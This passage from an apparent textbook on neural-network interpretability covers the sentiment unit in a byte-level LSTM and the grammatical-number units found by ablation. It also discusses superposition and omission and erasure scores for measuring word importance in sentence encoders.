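### The sentiment unit

The best-known single unit in a recurrent language network tracks whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input also changes how the previous hidden state feeds into the gates.

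To use the network as an encoder, they ran a text through it and took the final cell state, passed through tanh, as the embedding. They then trained linear classifiers to predict from the embedding whether a review was positive. One unit stood out in the classifiers' weights. On film reviews from IMDB, its final values fell into two well-separated groups, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit's value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 values.

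The gap of 0.58 points measures what the other 4,095 units add once the classifier already has the sentiment unit. If those units contained a second complete copy of the sentiment information, they would add nothing, and the gap would be zero. So a small gap doesn't show that this one unit represents almost all the sentiment information the network retains, which is what Radford and colleagues take it to suggest.

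The evidence that the network uses the unit is better. Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or at −1 for every byte. It produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!" at 1 and complaints about broken products and wasted money at −1. The negative reviews sometimes contained a favourable sentence ("Like the cover, Fits good"), which they suggest may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. They show random samples and don't count how often the method worked, but the difference between the two sets is plain. Changing this unit is enough to change the sentiment of the output. The experiment did not test whether the network could still write a consistently angry review without the unit.

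Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, looked for sentiment in the other 4,095 units. Using the weights that Radford and colleagues had released, they trained classifiers on the whole final cell state, on the sentiment unit alone, and on the cell state without that unit. They used four collections of reviews: sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, customer reviews of products, and the much longer IMDB reviews. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

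| Units available to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Products | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

In every column, the remaining units together were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. On IMDB, where that unit had seemed nearly sufficient on its own, the others reached 91.77%. Deleting the sentiment unit raised accuracy on the Treebank by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of that size. Donnelly and Roegiest write that the unit seems to hinder the classifier there, but it is safer to treat such a small rise as no difference.

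They then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on those, and repeated this 1,000 times on the Treebank. Most of the random sets beat the sentiment unit, whose accuracy lay in the lower tail of the distribution. When they deleted units in order of weight, starting with the largest, accuracy fell to the sentiment unit's level only when about 100 units were left. A few other units rivalled the sentiment unit on their own, while many were nearly useless. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from much of the cell state, though one unit carries it in an unusually convenient form.

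However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's input. The unit was still active while the network read each review, and the recurrent weights could pass its value to any other unit. Some of the sentiment information they found in other units may therefore have been copied from it. Training a classifier on the other units after holding this one at zero while the network reads would settle the question.

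The final state depends heavily on the most recent words. Adding the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Treebank reduced the accuracy of the classifier with all the units from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. One added word made little difference to the long IMDB reviews, but ten brought accuracy to about 50%. Classifiers that used the mean of the cell states over the whole text were barely affected. These results agree with Radford and colleagues' own plots, in which the sentiment unit rises and falls within a review. They describe it as an estimate of local sentiment, so a label such as "the reviewer's opinion" would be too broad.

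### Two units for grammatical number

Subject–verb agreement provides a more thorough test of whether the network uses such a unit. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although the nearest noun is plural. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a two-layer LSTM, with 650 units per layer, that other researchers had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The team gave it the beginning of a sentence and counted its answer as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of structure and number, so that they could trace a fall in accuracy to a particular kind of sentence.

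They then ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn by fixing its activation at zero, and reran the tests. Only ablating unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when the intervening noun differed in number from the subject. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "little change" means a loss of less than ten points.

| Sentence | Subject | Intervening noun | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
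|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | singular | none | 100 | little change | little change |
| the boys greet | plural | none | 100 | little change | little change |
| the boy near the car greets | singular | singular | 99.2 | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | singular | plural | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
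| the boys near the cars greet | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change |

Ablating unit 776 impairs performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and ablating unit 988 only on those with singular subjects, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural and the singular unit. Neither ablation impairs performance on the simplest sentences, which rules out a general decline in the network's predictions.

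On sentences taken from real text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing the singular unit, unit 988, had no comparable effect, so this test alone would not have been enough to find it.

### How the gates hold a number

Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units use the LSTM's gates to do this.

The singular unit has to store the number of "boy" at that word, keep it through "near the cars", and output it just before the verb. The table shows how an idealised singular unit does this. The gate values come from the ideal solution described by Lakretz and colleagues, but the candidate value of −0.9 is invented for the example.

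| Word | Forget gate $f$ | Input gate $i$ | Output gate $o$ | Cell state $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0: erase the old content | 1: store the candidate, −0.9 | – | −0.9 |
| near | 1: keep | 0: store nothing | – | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | – | −0.9 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 1: output the value | −0.9 |

The candidate value at "cars" may well differ from the stored value, but it has no effect because the input gate is at 0. If the sentence begins with "boys" instead, the singular unit's input gate stays shut and its cell holds roughly nothing, while the plural unit does the reverse.

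The output gate now passes $\tanh(-0.9) \approx -0.72$ to the layer that predicts the next word. In the real network, the singular unit has negative weights to singular verb forms and positive weights to plural forms. If these weights were −2 and +2, the unit would add 1.43 to the score of "greets" and subtract 1.43 from the score of "greet". In a model that exponentiates scores to get probabilities, this multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by $e^{2.86}$, or about 17. Setting the unit to zero removes this contribution, so the other units determine the prediction.

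This also explains why each ablation hurts performance for only one grammatical number. After a plural subject, the singular unit is already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes little. The effect of setting a unit to zero depends on its normal activity, and doing this to a unit that was strongly active after both singular and plural subjects would have hurt performance for both.

The recorded gates followed this scheme, except that the input gate was lower but not yet fully closed at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. The delay may also explain why, in sentences with singular subjects, the cell state of the singular unit lies below −1 just before the verb. Candidates lie between −1 and 1, so a single step that also erases the old content could not produce such a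 value, and the unit must build it up over more than one word.

### The unit that times the gates

The gates of the number units need a signal for when a subject–verb dependency is open. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They labelled each word with its syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth climbs to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth usually grows with position, so they picked a set of words in which depth and position were uncorrelated. A linear model predicting depth from the hidden state explained about 85% of the variance in depth on new sentences, and a small group of units had unusually large weights in the model.

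The activity of unit 1150, one of the group, was easy to interpret. It rose from the subject to the main verb, then dropped abruptly. This pattern held when adverbs, prepositional phrases or a relative clause with its own verb came in between, so the drop wasn't simply a response to the next verb.

The weights suggest that unit 1150 controls when the number units keep or replace the number they store. Compared with the other recurrent weights into the number units' gates, its weights were extreme, strongly positive to the forget gates (8 and 11 standard deviations from the mean) and strongly negative to the input gates (16 and 7). While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored number. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes the gates the other way, and the number units can store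 a new number. The two number units also inhibit each other, which helps give the output layer a single number.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. On most of the tests with an intervening noun, ablating all the depth-related units together lowered accuracy more than ablating random groups of the same size, though for plural subjects with a singular noun in between, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But unit 1150 was also among the 1,300 units ablated one at a time, and only units 776 and 988 had an exceptional effect. The evidence for its role is therefore its timing and its weights. Perhaps other units can keep the gates in position when it is missing, as in the example of the two units that add up.

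### Number over short distances

A code is local if one unit or very few units carry a property, and distributed if many units carry it jointly. This LSTM uses both kinds of code for agreement. It still handled agreement in "the boy greets" when any single unit was ablated, so something other than the two number units had to carry the number in that sentence.

Lakretz and colleagues removed units 776 and 988 from the recorded activations. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining units' activations at the subject to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. They then applied it, without retraining, to later words in sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject. They measured performance by the area under the curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random plural case above a random singular one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0.5 for guessing,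 and 0 for one that ranks every pair the wrong way round.

The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about zero at the second noun. This means that the units still represented number in the same way, but the number of "cars" instead of "boy". If the information had been gone, the score would have fallen to 0.5. The same test on the two number units alone gave high scores throughout.

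They found ten of these short-range units in the second layer, with separate weights to singular and plural verb forms. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten did. These units complete the explanation of the ablation table. Without the singular unit, "the boy near the car" still gets the right verb because the short-range units take their number from "car", which is singular like "boy". In "the boy near the cars", they take the wrong number from "cars".

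Whether grammatical number is held in two units alone depends on the sentence. The network relies on them almost entirely when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb, but it can do without them when the subject and verb are next to each other. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two units nearly always held the correct number even when the network got the verb wrong. They think the short-range units may outweigh these two in those cases.

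### Twenty networks and a predicted failure

A finding from one network could be an accident. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search in Italian with one existing LSTM and 19 more that they trained from different random starting weights. This time they ranked the units by the effect of ablating each one alone, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten.

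When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, every network's accuracy fell to chance after losing fewer than four units, and on average two were enough. Removing more units lowered average accuracy to about 10%, far below chance, because the networks chose the singular verb nearly every time. They evidently default to the singular and use the long-range units mostly to mark the plural. A search for units that encode the singular may therefore find little, since the network can represent "singular" by the absence of a plural signal.

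The gates behaved as in English in 19 of the 20 networks, although the arrangement of units varied. Seven networks used a unit that was positive for one number and negative for the other, whereas the English network had a separate unit for each. Gender agreement also relied on a few units. Ablating three of them brought accuracy close to chance on sentences like "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"), where the adjective agrees with the subject in gender. This training thus seems to regularly produce a local code for long-distance agreement, though the number of units and their signs depend on the starting weights.

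The discovery also led to the prediction that, if only one or two units can carry a noun's number past other nouns, the network should fail when it has to carry two numbers at once. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", "son" must agree with "avoids" and "girl" with "loves". The number of "son" occupies the long-range units, and "fathers" overwrites the number of "girl" in the short-range units. The network should therefore make errors on the inner verb, "loves", even though it is much closer to its subject than the outer verb is.

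The results matched the prediction. When the two subjects differed in number, the network did better than chance on the outer verb and worse than chance on the inner one. If the inner subject stood right next to its verb, as in "the son that the boy observes avoids", the network made more errors than usual but stayed above chance, presumably because the short-range units helped. When one dependency ended before the next began, it made almost no errors. I find it hard to see how anyone could have predicted this pattern from a list of correlated units alone, so the result strongly supports the account of how the units work.

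The same sentences are also hard for people. Lakretz and colleagues showed 61 Italian students sentences one word at a time and asked them to report mistakes. The students' errors followed a similar pattern to the network's, with more missed mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one. But the students stayed above chance on the long nested sentences, where the network fell below it.

### When should one unit carry one meaning?

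The sentiment and number units are striking, but they could be exceptions. A general reason to expect exceptions is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by storing them in overlapping directions. A feature here is any property that the network tracks. If feature $j$ has strength $a_j$ and a direction $v_j$ of length 1, the activations are the sum

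$$h = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

and reading off feature $k$ along its own direction gives

$$v_k \cdot h = a_k + \sum_{j \neq k} a_j\,(v_j \cdot v_k).$$

The second term is interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but $n$ units allow only $n$ such directions, so any further feature must overlap with some of the others.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the risk with five concepts stored in two units, where "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple". Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". If only "dog" is active, it reads as 1 and "apple" as 0.31, so the network can find the right concept by taking the largest value. If "dog" and "heart" are both active, each reads as 0.19 and "apple" as 0.62. The scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

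Searching for single units would be misleading under superposition. Each of the two units is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, so no short label fits it, and ablating it would damage several concepts at once. Researchers have usually trained a second model to separate the overlapping directions, then studied those directions instead of the units.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field accepted superposition on poor evidence, some of it his own. A famous example was a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes, which both have. He explains most of the remaining mixed responses by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which during training a unit comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. One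 unit detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of units have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An earlier project of his had found only 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but thezvi's *I Can See Everything* points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. A closer comparison is Cammarata's recheck of 500 random units in GPT-2 XL, where about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Better tools and looser criteria could both have contributed to the rise from 1.7% to about 70%, and Cammarata says the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds.

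IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He says the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This objection is fair, because a broad enough label will fit almost any set of examples. Answering it requires using the label to predict something new.

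Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given only a written description of a unit, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, replacing the unit's strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Most units had a single or clearly dominant function, but some were truly polysemantic.

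Like the sentiment unit, a unit can have one clear meaning without being the only place where the model keeps that information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each unit adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One unit adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its inputs look unrelated but its contribution is the same. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Yet they usually had to change many units to make the model get a fact wrong.

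### Do the 2026 findings apply to recurrent networks?

All three studies of language models concern transformers. Their units belong to blocks that process each position of the text separately, and the model recomputes them for every word, whereas an LSTM's cell state has to carry information from one word to the next. Commenting on the Goodfire studies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of the work to carry over to other companies' models, but perhaps only until fully recurrent designs become the norm.

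The gates in recurrent networks act on one unit at a time, which is a separate reason to expect readable units, as Radford and colleagues also suggest. Suppose a network stores two properties, $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1, as a mixture in two units, $(a+b,\ a-b)$. To forget $b$ and keep $a$, it has to change the units to $(a, a)$. If both properties are +1, the units must change from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The forget gate can only multiply, and no factor turns 0 into 1, so the network would have to recompute $a$ and write it back. If each unit held one property, forget gates of 1 and 0 would keep $a$ and erase $b$ in one step.

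This argument for a local code applies only to information that the network must hold for a long time and release at a particular point, such as the number of a subject or an open quotation mark, and not to information that can fade after a word or two. The English LSTM fits this pattern, since it uses two units for long distances and a larger group for short ones. But the argument only concerns what would be convenient, and sentiment, which the network presumably has to hold for many words, was both concentrated in one unit and spread over many.

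Small networks trained on brackets come closest to one unit per property. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to predict which symbols could come next in sequences of balanced brackets. With one type of bracket, an LSTM with a single hidden unit learned the task by counting up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. In an eight-unit LSTM trained on six interleaved types that had to balance separately, six units acted as separate counters. This network had more units than counts to track, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the properties outnumbered the units.

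Whether the units are easy to interpret also depends on the task. When two types of bracket had to nest properly, counting was not enough, because the network had to track which type it had opened last. None of the recurrent networks learned this, and the LSTM's units showed complicated patterns with no simple label. The type of network mattered even for plain counting. On sequences longer than those in training, with one type of bracket, the median LSTM got 100% right and the median GRU 84%. A GRU unit averages instead of adding, so it can't keep counting up as an LSTM cell can.

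## How much does each word change the sentence encoding?

The simplest way to find out what a word contributed to a sentence embedding is to delete the word, encode the rest of the sentence again and compare the two vectors. This comparison shows a word's effect on a particular sentence, whereas a unit's label describes a part of the network. Kádár and colleagues used the comparison to define the omission score, which they applied to a network that predicts images and to networks that predict words to see how they differ.

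### Deleting one word at a time

Let $S$ be a sentence, $S_{\setminus i}$ the same sentence without its $i$-th word, and $h_{end}$ the hidden state after the end-of-sentence symbol. The omission score of word $i$ is

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{end}(S),\, h_{end}(S_{\setminus i})\big).$$

The score is 0 if deleting the word leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 2, its maximum, if the deletion reverses the direction. In the original IMAGINET the score can't exceed 1, because Chrupała and colleagues clipped the activations between 0 and 5 instead of using tanh, so no coordinate is negative. Scoring a sentence of $n$ words takes $n+1$ runs of the encoder and requires no knowledge of its gates or weights.

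Kádár and colleagues applied the score to both halves of IMAGINET. For comparison, they also applied it to the separate language model, which was trained without images, and to SUM, a network that predicts the photograph from the plain sum of the caption's word vectors and so ignores word order. They trained all of these on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each, and scored the captions of 5,000 other photographs, about 260,000 words.

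For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", "baby" and "bed" had high scores in the image-predicting network, "laptop" had a slightly raised one, and the other words had low ones. To illustrate what these scores mean, the researchers retrieved the photo whose vector was closest to the image vector the network predicted. The full caption retrieved a photo of a baby on a bed with a laptop, but without "baby" it retrieved one of a man lying on a bed. In the word-predicting network, the scores for the same caption were much more even.

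### The score of a toy sentence

The toy encoder turned "Dogs chase cats" into (0.7, 0.25). If we delete "dogs", the encoder starts with "chase" and reaches (0, 0.5), and "cats" then takes it to (0.5, 0.25). The cosine between the two final vectors is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25}{0.743 \times 0.559} \approx 0.993,$$

where 0.743 and 0.559 are their lengths, so the omission score of "dogs" is about 0.007. The other two words work the same way.

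| Deleted word | Remaining sentence | Final vector | Cosine | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | chase cats | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| chase | dogs cats | (0.9, 0) | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| cats | dogs chase | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.851 | 0.149 |

"Dogs" and "cats" have the same candidate, (1, 0), but "cats" scores about twenty times as high, partly because the contribution of "dogs" decays. By the end of the sentence, "dogs" contributes only 0.2 to the first coordinate, while "cats" contributes 0.5. Deleting "cats" also doubles the second coordinate from 0.25 to 0.5, because the update for "cats" had halved the contribution of "chase". A word's score therefore includes both what the word added and what it overwrote.

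The score of "dogs" is so low because "cats" pushes the vector the same way. Deleting "dogs" shortens the vector by a quarter but barely turns it, and the cosine ignores length. If we delete both words, the vector becomes (0, 0.5) and the score is 0.664, more than four times the sum of the two separate scores. Interchangeable words can each look unimportant even though the embedding depends heavily on the pair.

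### Which kinds of words score high?

To look for general patterns, Kádár and colleagues used an automatic parser to give each word in the captions a part of speech and a dependency label. They then compared the scores for every label that occurred at least 1,250 times.

In the image-predicting network, nouns generally had the highest scores, followed by adjectives and then verbs. Function words, such as articles and prepositions, scored low. The word-predicting network and the separate language model were both sensitive to the loss of almost any kind of word, and the language model's scores were higher overall.

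The researchers also compared the two halves of IMAGINET by taking the ratio of their scores. The image-predicting network was more sensitive than the word-predicting one to nouns, adjectives, numerals and past participles, and less sensitive to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and present-tense verbs. Among grammatical functions, it was more sensitive to subjects, direct objects, adjectival modifiers and the root (the word at the top of the sentence's dependency tree). The preprint, which used another parser, also included objects of prepositions and the later members of coordinations, so the exact list depends somewhat on the tools.

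The low scores of verbs were surprising, since describing a scene seems to require them. Kádár and colleagues suggest that predicting images is a poor way to learn what verbs mean, which is plausible but untested. Another possible explanation is that the target vector comes from an image-recognition network, which may represent objects better than actions. Verbs may also be partly redundant, since a caption that mentions a baby, a bed and a laptop leaves few options for what the baby is doing.

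Most of these results matched what the researchers had expected from the training tasks, and they take this as validation of the method. This validation is fairly weak, because a crude rule that gave common words low scores would also rank nouns above articles. Models can also favor nouns without being trained on images. *TSDAE* (2021) reports a related test on transformers trained only on text, which finds the word whose deletion most reduces the cosine similarity between two related sentences. That word was a noun far more often than any other part of speech. The contrast between the two halves of IMAGINET is better evidence that the training task matters, since both halves learned from the same captions.

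### Do grammar and position matter?

A word such as "baby" might have a high omission score wherever it occurs. To measure how much a word's dependency label and position also matter, Kádár and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict each word's omission score. The simplest regression uses only the word itself. The others also use its dependency label, its position (first, second, third, middle or one of the last three), or both, and the effect of each can differ from word to word. The researchers fitted the regressions on 100,000 words and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of the variance in omission scores that each regression explains.

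| Network | Word only | Word and grammatical function | Word and position | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINET, predicting images | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.523 |
| IMAGINET, predicting words | 0.364 | 0.451 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| Separate language model | 0.358 | 0.415 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| SUM | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.661 | 0.670 |

In the word-predicting network, adding position to word identity nearly doubles the explained variance, from 0.364 to 0.703. Adding grammatical function then raises it by only 0.012. According to the regression's coefficients, words near the end of the sentence have the largest effect, as one would expect from a network that needs mostly recent words to predict the next one.

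In the image-predicting network, position and grammatical function together add only 0.033 to the 0.490 that word identity explains. Kádár and colleagues stress that function still helps when the regression already includes the word and its position, raising the figure from 0.506 to 0.523. They conclude that the network treats the same word differently depending on its role in the sentence.

SUM is the natural control for this claim because it has no access to word order, and its results weaken the claim. The same step raises the figure for SUM from 0.661 to 0.670, about half as much. Kádár and colleagues attribute SUM's small gains to words that were missing from the data used for fitting. But a word's score also depends on the other words in the sentence, even in a plain sum. With the toy's candidates as word vectors, "dogs chase cats" adds up to (2, 1), and deleting "dogs" gives a score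 of 0.051, compared with 0.293 in "dogs chase". If subjects tend to occur in shorter captions or next to less similar words, for example, the label "subject" will help to predict the score even in a network that ignores grammar. The regressions are compatible with a real effect of grammar in the image-predicting network, but that effect could be very small after allowing for such differences in context.

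The researchers also suggest that the image-predicting network may encode further structure, because its scores are the hardest to predict even with all three kinds of information. This is conjecture, because the regressions also leave a third of the variance unexplained for SUM, which encodes no structure.

They then looked for words whose scores depended most on their grammatical function. The top seven included "baby", "dog", "clock" and "zebra". All seven scored high as subjects or roots and low as later members of a coordination, such as "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". Kádár and colleagues think such a word shares its contribution with the more important first member. That would be the same effect as with "dogs" and "cats", and two words with similar vectors are enough to produce it, even if the model doesn't represent coordination.

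Nouns that modify other nouns, like "clock" in "clock tower", usually scored low, but the preprint reports two exceptions. "Water" scored high, and the researchers point out that it often changes the picture completely, as in "water skiing" or "water balloon". "Zebra" also scored high, but because the parser had often mislabelled it as a modifier in phrases like "zebra browsing", where it is the subject. The scores fitted the correct analysis better than the parser's label, so parsing errors may also have hidden some of the effect of grammar in the regressions.

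In the image-predicting network, early words had higher scores than the regression would otherwise predict, and so did the last word, to a lesser degree. Captions tend to begin with their topic, as in "two zebras are grazing in tall grass on a savannah". Kádár and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect the topic and give it more weight, and in their discussion they write that it learns an abstract representation of information structure. Here too, the interpretation goes further than the result, because the regression supports only the preference for early words. A network could acquire that preference by learning that the start of a caption is usually informative, without representing topics.

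Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, separated the effects of position and content in more recent caption encoders, which are transformers. They divided each caption into six segments, replaced all but one with padding and moved that one through all six positions. Whichever segment they used, the encoder retrieved the right image most often when the segment came first. Moving the opening segment to the end reduced accuracy from 0.581 to 0.278. In an encoder trained on captions with their sentences in random order, accuracy still fell from 0.581 to 0.382, so the usual order of captions explains only part of these encoders' preference for the first position. These results do not establish what happened in IMAGINET's GRU, but the experiment would be easy to repeat there.

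An experiment by Chrupała and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the image-predicting network uses word order in some way. When they scrambled the words of captions, a version trained on images alone became substantially worse at retrieving the right photograph. This test measures the network's output, so it doesn't depend on how one interprets changes in the hidden state.

### What can a low score hide?

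Deleting a word usually leaves an ungrammatical sentence. A network trained on normal captions has had little input like "a sits on a bed", so part of the change in the encoding may come from the broken grammar rather than the loss of "baby". This problem is probably worse for the networks that predict words, and may be one reason they are sensitive to the loss of function words. *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents* (2023) avoids the problem for encoders that average the vectors of all positions. It encodes the intact sentence and leaves the word's vector out of the average. However, the vectors of the other words still contain any information that came from the omitted word.

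Ignoring the length of $h$ is harmless for the image-predicting network, because its training in the 2017 study depends only on the direction of its prediction, $Vh$, which doubling $h$ would not change. But the word-predicting network turns $Lh$, where $L$ is another matrix of learned weights, into probabilities by exponentiating. A longer $h$ therefore makes its predictions more confident, and the omission score doesn't measure this effect.

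Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, therefore score the relative change in length separately, though they use sums of fixed word vectors rather than a trained encoder. In the toy sentence, this reverses the ranking of the words. The length changes by 25% without "dogs", 21% without "chase" and 14% without "cats". Their method multiplies the length score by a cosine score and a third score for single coordinates. Multiplying only the length and cosine scores would still rank "dogs" last, because its cosine score is so close to zero.

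The cosine also depends on the scale of each unit. Suppose the toy example's second coordinate were four times as large everywhere, and the weights applied to it in the next layer were a quarter of the size. The network's predictions would be the same, but the omission scores would become 0.011 for "dogs", 0.427 for "chase" and 0.084 for "cats", so the verb would now be the most important word. The original scores are relevant for users who compare embeddings by cosine, since they measure the change those users will see. They are less reliable as a measure of what matters for the network's predictions.

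For the same reason, comparing the size of the scores between networks is risky. Kádár and colleagues interpret the separate language model's higher scores as greater sensitivity to changes in the input. But in some networks all sentences have similar vectors. In the raw Mamba states that Wagh and Singh examined, replacing the entire sentence would typically give a score of only 0.0001. To judge whether a score is high, one would have to know how far apart unrelated sentences are in each network.

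Even without these problems, readers can't tell from a single number what changed in the encoding. Deleting "chase" from the toy sentence sets the verb coordinate to zero, so the encoding retains no information about the verb. Yet "chase" scores less than half as high as "cats", whose deletion leaves both coordinates well above zero.

Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely change its encoding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the sentence encoder SONAR and a long sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may not be available" gave a cosine of 0.98 between the two encodings, so the omission score of "not" is about 0.02. A two-word change that kept the sentence affirmative had a larger effect, with a cosine of 0.96.

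A word with a low omission score can still have a consistent effect on the encoding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) uses a model that matches texts to images, and subtracts the embedding of a concept from the embedding of "not" plus that concept. The difference was 31% as long as an embedding. If the two embeddings have the same length, their cosine is about 0.95, so the omission score for "not" would be only 0.05. But the differences for separate concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. The omission score discards the information in that direction.

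### Erasing words and units to see what happens to a decision

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, also delete words, but they measure the effect on a classifier's decision. Let $P$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and let $\ell = -\log P$ be its error. If $\ell_{\neg w}$ is the error without the word $w$, the importance of $w$ in that text is

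$$I(w) = \frac{\ell_{\neg w} - \ell}{\ell},$$

and the importance of a word in general is the average over the texts that contain it. (The formula in the original paper subtracts the other way round, but its reported scores have the sign used here.)

Unlike the omission score, this score can be positive or negative. It is positive if the classifier does worse without the word and negative if it does better. In a bidirectional LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, one of the most negative scores was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The review is negative, and erasing the word reduced the error by 90%. Other misleading words were "shame", which described something in a film's plot, and "enjoying", in a sentence about what the reviewer should have been feeling. The omission score can show that these words changed the vector,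 but not that they pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer.

The disadvantages are that the method requires a labelled task and that its scores depend on the classifier's confidence. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.5, the score is about 68, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 scores only 1. This makes one of the main results harder to interpret. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the two-directional LSTM, 32 in the ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in a recurrent network without gates. Li and colleagues suggest that gates help a network focus on words that express sentiment. However, the networks with higher scores were also more accurate, and if they were also more confident, that alone would raise their scores.

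The same formula works for anything one can erase. Li and colleagues applied it to hidden units and single coordinates of the word vectors by setting them to zero in small non-recurrent networks that label words, for example with their part of speech. In the higher layers, importance was lower and more evenly spread over the units, so the decision depended less on any one of them. Among the coordinates of one common set of word vectors, number 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, number 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, accuracy did not fall. Both coordinates were associated with word frequency. A high score therefore means that a trained network relies on a unit or coordinate, but a network retrained without it may be just as accurate.

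Li and colleagues also addressed redundancy, by looking for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal changes the classifier's label $L$:

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e,$$

where $e$ is the text and $e-D$ is what remains of it. Such a search can find a pair like "dogs" and "cats" even when neither word has much effect alone. But a text of 120 words, the average length of the hotel reviews they used, has $2^{120}$ possible subsets, far too many to try. They trained a second network to choose the words instead, with a reward of $1/|D|$ whenever the label changed and a penalty for scattered choices. For classifiers that rated one aspect of a hotel, such as its location or service, it usually removed phrases about that aspect. With an LSTM classifier, it had to remove more words than with a classifier that used attention, and it sometimes removed passages about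 other aspects. Since the search is approximate, these sets are not necessarily the smallest, and some of the extra words may come from the search rather than the classifier.

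## How can a word's influence be traced through the gates?

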